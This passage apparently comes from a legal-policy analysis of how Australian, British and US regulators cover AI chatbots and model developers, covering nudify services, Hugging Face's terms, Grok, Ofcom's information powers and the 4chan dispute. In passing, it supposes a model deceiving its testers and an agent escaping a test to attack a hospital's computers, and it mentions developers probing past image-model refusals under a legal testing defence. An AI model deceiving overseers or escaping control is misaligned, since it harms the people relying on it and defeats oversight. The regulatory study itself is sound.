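The later codes keep the earlier compromise for developers and again put most of the burden on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. A company that supplies models to businesses is automatically in the lowest risk tier and does not have to assess its risks. Model distribution platforms have their own duties.

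### Enforcement so far

eSafety has enforced these rules mainly against "nudify" services. In September 2025 it sent a formal warning to a British company whose websites let users turn photographs of real people into nude images. The eSafety Commissioner's *Formal Warning* (2025) classed each of the services as a high-impact generative AI service. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety action prevents services 'nudifying’ Australian school children*, the company's three services had about 100,000 Australian visits a month and had featured in cases involving pupils at Australian schools. The company had advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option. It withdrew the services from Australia.

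Ofcom's case against Itai Tech involved a similar product but covered only its age checks. eSafety could act against the British company because it had not done enough to stop users making sexual images of children, even if nobody else saw the images.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* reports that the withdrawn services later returned under new owners, with age checks. By then, three more services had withdrawn from Australia and another company had promised to comply. In May and June 2026, eSafety had found two providers in breach of the age-check rules in the age-restricted code. The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety takes action against another major ‘nudify’ service* describes a direction that gave one company 14 days to comply.

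The Hugging Face case matters more for developers. eSafety found that people in Australia were downloading models from the site and using them to make child exploitation material, including images of real children. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps to minimise the risk of such misuse. If Hugging Face fails to enforce the new terms, eSafety can seek a penalty. A content regulator thus got a condition placed on model developers worldwide without dealing with any of them directly.

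These results came through warnings and negotiation, so no court has tested whether the standard's AI provisions are sound. The eSafety Commissioner's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists one dispute before a court as of November 2026, a case against Telegram over terrorist material on its messaging service. No listed case that names the service concerns a general-purpose model. The standard has worked against small companies whose products had an obviously harmful purpose, but it is unknown whether it would work against a large developer that disputed its classification.

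### The draft duty of care

The Australian government published a draft of its digital duty of care bill on 7 September 2026, eleven weeks before Parliament passed the law. Parliament changed the penalties and may have changed other details, but the draft shows how ministers meant to treat AI. The Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would replace the industry codes and standards with a general duty. Anyone responsible for an online service would have to ensure "a safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable.

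The draft keeps designated internet services on its list of online services, so the law would still cover chatbots. It adds services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another online service. A person is responsible for a service if they provide it or are "in a position to exercise day-to-day control" of it. Each provider would have to assess the risks every year and before any change that could introduce new ones.

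The repeal could place new duties on developers. The low-risk status of enterprise services exists only in the standard and the codes. Without it, a developer that sells access to its model would owe the full duty of care for that service, like any other online service provider. Ministers could exempt services that pose little risk or have few Australian users, but the draft itself does not exempt model suppliers.

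It is less clear how much the duty would require of such a developer. What is "reasonably practicable" depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the person knows or ought to know about it, and the cost of reducing it. The developer could argue that only its customer knows who the users are, but it could change the model's behaviour for every customer at once, so a court might expect quite a lot of it.

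The draft also describes harm more broadly than the standard does. Its list of seriously harmful material and conduct includes encouraging suicide and giving instructions for a crime, and its list for children includes encouraging disordered eating. It covers harm from conduct "whether or not engaged in or experienced by a user", which could include the conduct of an AI agent, since an agent acts but is not a user. The draft exempts lawful private communications only if they are between consenting adults, so the exemption would not protect a company whose chatbot took part in the conversation.

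Platforms that distribute models might have vaguer duties under the draft, which lacks the standard's rule on which terms they must impose on people who upload models. The Commissioner could partly fill the gap by setting binding requirements for risk assessments, including benchmarks that companies must use. These requirements could specify how companies test their models, provided the tests relate to harms the Act covers.

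### Harmful material and dangerous capabilities

Australia's rules can still apply only to harms that fit the purposes of a content law. The standard requires a high-impact service to test whether its model will produce child exploitation or pro-terror material. Pro-terror material includes instructions for a terrorist attack, so the tests might cover some of the risks that worry people about frontier models, such as help with building a weapon. But the company has to test only what the model will write or draw for a user, not whether it can break into a computer network, deceive the people testing it or help to train a more powerful successor.

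The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect model weights from theft. Neither the standard nor the draft bill contains such a rule. eSafety could perhaps argue for requiring this protection on the grounds that a stolen model would make more child abuse images possible. That would be a roundabout way to regulate computer security, and a court might doubt that Parliament meant an online safety law to be used that way.

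The draft's reference to instructions for crime goes further, because a model that explains how to attack a hospital's computers would be producing seriously harmful material, and its provider would have to reduce the risk. But if an agent escaped from a test and carried out the attack itself, the provider's duty would depend on whether the agent was part of an online service used in Australia. An unreleased model in a foreign laboratory would not be part of such a service.

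### Pressure through contracts

A regulator that can only act against the company offering a product may still influence the model's developer through that company. A business with legal duties has reason to demand safety promises from its suppliers. For example, a small company whose picture app runs on a large developer's model would want a warranty that the model had been properly tested.

The Australian standard encourages this. When a provider assesses its risk, it must consider the terms on which it acquires content for its service. eSafety's guidance lists as a sign of low risk contracts that ban class 1 material and require the supplier to keep the risk of such content immaterial. This part of the guidance does not mention models, but the replies a company receives from a model through an API are arguably content it acquires from a supplier.

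But contracts are a weak substitute for a legal duty. A small firm usually has to accept a large developer's standard terms, which are more likely to restrict the customer than the developer. If the developer breaks a promise, only the customer can enforce it, and the customer may not want to damage the relationship. The note to section 22 also weakens the pressure on the developer, because a company that cannot see inside its supplier's model may rely on other safeguards instead of insisting on access.

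The Hugging Face example worked better because the standard spelled out the contract terms and the platform had something developers wanted. A regulator could apply the same approach to APIs by requiring companies to buy models only from suppliers that share their test results. If the rule covered enough customers, even a large developer might agree to share them. But a firm that runs a free downloaded model may have no supplier to negotiate with.

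### Britain's offences for image generators

Criminal law can apply to the maker of a tool even if no regulated service exists. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which also created section 216A, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Content law has great difficulty covering someone who retrains a downloaded model for this purpose on their own computer, but that person commits the offence even before making any images or posting anything online.

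After the Grok scandal, ministers also used the Act to introduce an offence aimed at those who make or supply nudification tools, which create intimate images of people without their consent. The offence fills part of the gap that the Itai Tech case exposed.

Both offences depend on the tool's purpose, so they probably do not cover the developer of a general-purpose model that other people misuse. If a company releases a poorly safeguarded image model for designers and illustrators, and someone adapts it to generate child abuse images, only the person who adapted it has committed the crime of making a child abuse image generator. This is a sensible limit for an offence that carries a prison sentence, but it means another law would have to deal with careless developers. The police and prosecutors, not Ofcom, also have to bring the cases, and they need evidence against a particular person or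 company.

The same Act deals with an obstacle to testing. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime in Britain, so a developer that tested whether its model would produce one risked committing the offence if it did. Companies could test whether a model refused certain requests, but they could not keep trying to get past its refusals without that risk. In November 2025 the government announced a defence that lets ministers authorise developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

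The defence permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can produce could choose not to apply. Ministers could press chatbot providers to test by using section 216A to require risk assessments, since a company with permission to test would struggle to justify an assessment based on guesswork.

Australia's standard already obliges high-impact services to test their models for the risk of child exploitation material, but the legal protection for this testing appears narrower. According to the draft bill, Australian criminal law protects people who handle such material in good faith for the sole purpose of helping the Commissioner perform certain functions. A company testing its own model to meet its own duties may not qualify. The draft would let the Commissioner use false identities to generate material with AI services, but only where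 producing or possessing the material is not an offence. She therefore could not use that power to test directly whether a chatbot will make child abuse images.

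## Whether content regulators have the information, skills and reach to act

Britain's new testing defence lets developers lawfully test whether an image model will produce child abuse images. To act on the results, Ofcom would have to obtain them, judge whether the tests were sound and enforce its decision against a company that may have no office in Britain.

### What Ofcom can demand, and from whom

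Ofcom can demand information from many more companies than it can regulate. Under section 100 of the UK's Online Safety Act, it can require any information it needs to carry out its online safety functions, or to decide whether to use them. The Act lists who may have to provide this information, including providers of user-to-user, search and pornography services, and anyone else who appears to Ofcom to have it or to be able to generate or obtain it.

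Ofcom can therefore send a notice to a developer that runs no regulated service. Suppose Ofcom is investigating a small company whose picture app runs on a large developer's model. The small company may not know how often the model produces illegal images, but Ofcom can ask the developer. Ofcom can also demand information for research or to help it write codes of practice, so it does not need to suspect a breach.

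Ofcom can issue a notice requiring the recipient to generate information that does not yet exist, so it can tell a company to test an algorithm and send in the results. With at least seven days' notice, it can also require a regulated service to let an authorised person watch remotely while the algorithm runs or the test takes place.

This live access also covers providers of "ancillary services", such as payment companies, that support a regulated service. A developer whose model powers part of a social network might count as one. If it does not, Ofcom can ask for test results but has to trust the developer's account of how it ran the tests.

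Section 104 also lets Ofcom appoint an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person", if it suspects that a regulated service is breaking its duties. The expert writes a report at the company's expense. Anyone who provides relevant services to the company must give the expert reasonable help, as must other providers of internet services. A developer that supplies a social network's chatbot through an API seems to fit both descriptions. Under section 130, Ofcom can begin enforcement against anyone who refuses. The expert could therefore question the developer about its model, but only for a report on the social network's compliance.

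| What Ofcom can do | To the provider of a regulated service | To a developer with no regulated service |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes, if it needs them for its online safety functions |
| Require a test and its results | Yes | Probably, if the request is proportionate |
| Watch a system or test live | Yes | Only if the developer counts as an ancillary service or similar supplier |
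| Require help for an outside expert | Yes, and the provider pays | Yes, if the developer supplies relevant services or provides an internet service |
| Interview current and former staff | Yes, during an investigation | No |
| Fine it for ignoring a notice | Yes | Yes |
| Seek its prosecution for ignoring a notice | Yes | No |

Section 107 adds powers to enter and inspect premises and to carry out audits. Someone who knowingly gives Ofcom false information, or destroys documents to keep them from the regulator, can go to prison for up to two years. Ofcom can also make a regulated provider name a senior manager. That manager commits an offence if the provider commits one and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

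Companies can challenge an excessive notice because the Act requires every demand to be proportionate. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies challenged Ofcom's requests for data on content moderation but failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. The ruling should help Ofcom if an AI company objects to handing over large amounts of test data, although records about a model may raise harder questions of trade secrecy.

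### Training data, evaluations and unreleased models

Ofcom must state in each notice why it needs the information, which limits how far it can look into a developer's work. If it were investigating illegal images on a social network, it could reasonably ask whether the developer had trained the network's image generator on child abuse material. It would struggle to justify demanding the whole training set, and few people at Ofcom could analyse billions of files. A request for a summary of the data's sources, and for the results of a search for known abuse images, would be easier to justify and produce more useful information.

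Ofcom can ask for some of a developer's safety evaluations on the same basis. Terrorism offences are priority offences, so tests of whether a social network's chatbot would help someone plan an attack are relevant to the network's duties. The Act gives Ofcom no reason to ask for tests of whether a model deceives its developers or could help to build its own successor, or to ask how well a developer protects its model weights.

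A regulated service must assess the risks before any significant change, so Ofcom could ask a social network about a new model it was about to add to its app. Before then, a model still in the laboratory has no users for the Act to protect. Ofcom might argue that it needed to know about upcoming models to write its codes of practice. That could justify a few general questions to developers, but probably not an inspection of an unreleased model.

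Ofcom will also be unable to see some private conversations. When a child dies, section 101 lets Ofcom collect information for a coroner about the child's use of a regulated service, including what the child saw and how an algorithm brought it to them. But Ofcom can require this information only from regulated services and certain companies connected with them. If a teenager had confided in a standalone chatbot that the Act doesn't cover, the coroner would probably have to approach the company without Ofcom's help.

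Where the duties apply, a company gains little by leaving a risk out of its assessment. If Ofcom finds that a service has failed to assess its risks properly and that one of them could cause serious harm in Britain, section 134 lets it apply the safety duties as if the company had identified that risk. This would be useful against a social network whose published risk assessment omitted its chatbot.

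### Whether Ofcom can judge what it finds

Ofcom has been building its knowledge of AI for several years. Telecompaper's *Ofcom publishes approach to AI adoption for coming year* describes Ofcom's third annual statement of its AI plans, which includes case studies from the previous 12 months. The plans cover the safe use of AI across all the industries Ofcom regulates, including broadcasting, telephones and post as well as online content.

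In November 2026 Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper with supporting evidence on how people in Britain engage with AI companions and what that could mean for online safety. Ofcom cannot yet regulate many of these companions, but the research should help it write rules if ministers bring those companions under the Act.

Ofcom already does work close to this. To find out whether a companion app encourages self-harm, a regulator needs to understand how lonely teenagers use it, design realistic test conversations and check whether the company's safeguards keep working over several weeks. Ofcom has studied children's use of media for years, and it used test accounts in its Grok investigation. A new body would have to learn to do all this and to run an investigation that survives a court challenge.

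Evaluating a frontier model requires different skills, and knowing how a social network recommends videos is little help. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need secure computers, biologists who know which steps are difficult and, ideally, a version of the model without its usual refusals. They also have to work hard to draw out the model's abilities, because a poor tester can mistake a failure to find a danger for proof that there isn't one.

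Ofcom could hire outside specialists as skilled persons, and the companies under investigation would pay. That would be sensible for an occasional case about a social network's chatbot. But Ofcom would still need enough experts of its own to choose the right questions and notice a weak report. It would be competing for those experts with the AI Security Institute and with developers that can pay far more.

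There is also disagreement over whether Ofcom uses the judgement it already has. Wright told the Lords committee in November 2026 that a list of dos and don'ts for online services goes out of date almost as soon as it is written, so he still favours a law based on broad principles (Communications and Digital Committee). Under such a law, the regulator has the difficult job of deciding what the principles mean for products that Parliament never considered. If Woods is right that Ofcom has concentrated on the measures the Act spells out, Ofcom may be slow to do this for AI, however many engineers it employs.

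Ofcom should probably oversee what chatbots do to their users, while a specialist body evaluates the most capable models. The two would need to share their findings, since the same weakness in a model might help a terrorist and harm a child. Extending Ofcom's duties to chatbots is a reasonable use of its expertise, but that expertise is a weak reason for it to inspect frontier laboratories as well.

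### Fines and court orders against foreign companies

The Act's rule on UK links makes it easy for a foreign service to come under British law, even if it has few British users. But the duties cover only how the service operates in Britain or affects users there. An American company can meet them by changing its product only for British users, or by blocking those users.

If a company breaks its duties, Ofcom can fine it, order it to put things right, and ask a British court to enforce the order. But a court order only works if the company has something to lose in Britain. For companies that do not, Ofcom can ask a court for what it calls "business disruption measures". According to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026), these can require payment providers and advertisers to withdraw their services from a site, or internet providers to block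 it in Britain.

These measures might be especially effective against AI apps. Many run on a model that another company supplies. If that supplier counts as an ancillary service, a court could perhaps order it to cut off an app that ignores the law. A nudification site can find a new payment company more easily than it can replace a good image model. But such an order would not work if the site ran a downloaded model, which no supplier can switch off.

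Ofcom said in February 2026 that the law sets a high bar for blocking a site and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression. Blocking a general-purpose chatbot would be even harder to justify, because it would cut off millions of people who use it for work or homework. Users can also get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

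### The dispute with 4chan

Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American site for anonymous discussion, has shown how little a fine can achieve abroad. The site has more than 20 million monthly visitors, about 1.4 million of them in Britain, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster*. Those British visitors give Ofcom a strong argument that the site has links with the United Kingdom, even though its operator has no presence there.

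On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan a formal notice asking for its assessment of the risk of illegal content. 4chan did not answer, so Ofcom opened an investigation in June and fined it £20,000 in October for ignoring that notice and a second one about its worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records a further penalty of £100 a day for up to 60 days.

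In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for failing to keep children away from pornography, with £50,000 for having no proper risk assessment and £20,000 for gaps in its terms of service. Ofcom also set daily penalties totalling £800, which could add about £48,000 by the start of June. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as he had done before.

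By then 4chan was suing Ofcom. In August 2025 it and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had asked a federal court in Washington to declare the Online Safety Act unenforceable against them. Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025) reports their claim that Ofcom was deliberately undermining the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States.

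Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' case against Ofcom on 15 September 2026. Foreign governments and their agencies are normally immune from lawsuits in American courts, and he rejected the forums' argument that Ofcom fell under the exception for commercial activity. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the judge said the suit failed because the forums were using it as a "sword" to attack Ofcom, not as a "shield" in their own defence. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands breached the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America.

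The judge's comments on collecting the fines were much less helpful to Ofcom. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) quotes the judge as noting that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. They also do not have to enforce foreign penalties, even ones that raise no constitutional problem. These remarks do not bind a later court, and Byrne is hardly neutral, but they suggest that Ofcom would struggle to collect the fines through American courts.

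Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, acknowledged to a committee of MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political website Guido Fawkes, which reported her evidence that companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act. In March, Ofcom had counted 16 fines against six companies, so the two totals must have been counted differently.

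The same evidence shows that fines can still change what people in Britain see. Four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British visitors, while three were still running unchanged. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and reported that the site now had age checks. Byrne also writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. Open defiance therefore seems to be rare, although the other platforms may not have complied fully.

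Members of the US Congress have responded with two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act. Both would remove the immunity of foreign regulators that try to censor Americans, so the targets of their orders could sue them in American courts. Either could remove the ground on which Ofcom won in September. Byrne is campaigning for the GRANITE Act, but both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

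### How far the 4chan problem applies to AI companies

Ofcom has more leverage over the largest developers than over 4chan. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and all three sell to British businesses. Ofcom could pursue their British assets without an American court's help, and the companies would not want their customers to see them defy the law. They are more likely to challenge Ofcom's interpretation of the law, as Meta has. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports that Meta told a court Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of "unprecedented" size. A victory for Meta could also reduce the fines that AI companies face.

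Enforcement problems like those with 4chan are more likely with small companion apps and nudification services, whose owners may have no staff or money in Britain. The problem is worst with downloadable models, because blocking a website does not remove the copies people already have.

Ofcom may therefore have the most power in practice over the companies that are most willing to comply. This is an argument for quicker ways to disrupt the worst services. Byrne expects Ofcom to ask Parliament for power to have sites blocked before it finishes an investigation, which he opposes as censorship. A temporary block might be justified for a site devoted to making sexual images of children, but Parliament would need to limit the power carefully, because Ofcom could otherwise cut off lawful speech before proving a breach.

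### The Information Commissioner and Grok

Some regulators can investigate a developer without first identifying a platform or search engine, because their laws are not about content. Britain's data protection law, for example, covers the use of personal data (information about an identifiable living person). It applies to the company that decides why and how to use the data, whether or not anyone publishes the result.

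The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February 2026, the same day Ofcom said it could not investigate the illegal images made by the standalone Grok service. Ofcom reported that the ICO would examine how the companies had both developed and deployed Grok. The ICO would consider whether they had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in appropriate safeguards to stop Grok from generating harmful manipulated images with people's data.

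A photograph of a recognisable woman is personal data. If a man uploads one to the standalone Grok app and asks it to remove her clothes, xAI processes her data to make the new picture, even if he never shows it to anyone. The ICO, unlike Ofcom, can therefore ask xAI why it let the app do this.

The investigation of Grok's development can also extend to its training data. Developers commonly train image models on huge collections of internet photographs, many of which show real people. The ICO can ask where xAI obtained any such photographs, what legal basis it had for using them, and whether it considered how the finished model might affect the people in them. Content law covers these decisions only indirectly, if at all.

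The ICO can order a company to change or stop its use of personal data, and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An order to stop a particular use of people's photographs could force xAI to redesign its image editor for everyone in Britain. But the ICO could have as much difficulty as Ofcom in collecting a fine from an American company that refused to pay.

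Data protection law still doesn't cover many of the things that worry people about AI. A sexual image of an entirely invented child may be criminal, but it is not information about an identifiable person. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may use no personal data in its answer. The ICO could ask how a developer protects the personal data it holds, but it has no general power to check whether someone could steal a model's weights or whether an agent could escape from a test. It can examine a developer's training methods closely, but only for their effects on personal data.

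### Financial and consumer regulators

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, has started to consider whether it should also oversee general-purpose AI models. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director who led the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services, argued in July 2026 that the regulator should examine whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating as they come to influence people's financial decisions.

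Mills said that more than a quarter of British consumers already trusted such tools for financial advice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* that many did not realise they lacked the protection they would have with a regulated adviser. Someone who loses her savings after bad advice from a regulated firm can seek compensation, but it is much less clear who is responsible if the advice came from a chatbot.

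He also warned that financial firms were coming to depend on a few technology providers. If many banks used the same model to detect fraud or approve loans, one bad update could affect them all at once. This risk does not involve hosted content. The Treasury can already designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which lets financial regulators oversee the services it provides to banks and insurers. That power could cover a model developer, but it would not help a customer who asked a chatbot about her pension. Ministers would probably have to change the list of activities that the FCA regulates in order to regulate that conversation as financial advice.

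In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated companion chatbots as a consumer protection problem. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from keeping users engaged. It used a power that lets it demand reports for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Because most of the companies are American, the FTC also avoids the cross-border difficulty that Ofcom has had with 4chan.

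The FTC cannot impose new safety rules through its study alone. If it found that a company had misled parents about its safeguards, it could bring a deception case. It can also act against unfair business practices. But under these laws, the FTC would find it much harder to pursue a developer that was honest about a dangerous model or never sold it to consumers.

### How the regulators work together

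The Grok case shows why regulators need to cooperate. Ofcom was looking at what appeared on X and the ICO at how the companies had used people's photographs, but both needed to understand the same image editor. Ofcom said it was in close contact with the ICO. The two also belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, along with the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority. The forum helps its members share expertise and avoid giving companies contradictory advice, but it has no enforcement powers of its own.

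Regulators cannot always share what they learn with each other. The Online Safety Act extends existing disclosure restrictions to information Ofcom collects under the Act, so Ofcom needs a legal ground to pass a company's documents to another body. These limits protect trade secrets and make companies more willing to answer fully, but two regulators may have to ask a developer separately for the same test results.

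Section 114 lets Ofcom share information with overseas regulators that ministers have listed in regulations. Outside criminal cases, Ofcom can share it only to help them with work that corresponds to its own online safety functions. Ofcom could therefore help the European Commission with its Digital Services Act investigation of Grok if the Commission is on the list. It would be much less able to share evidence for an AI Act case about an agent that escaped from a laboratory, because Ofcom has no corresponding function.
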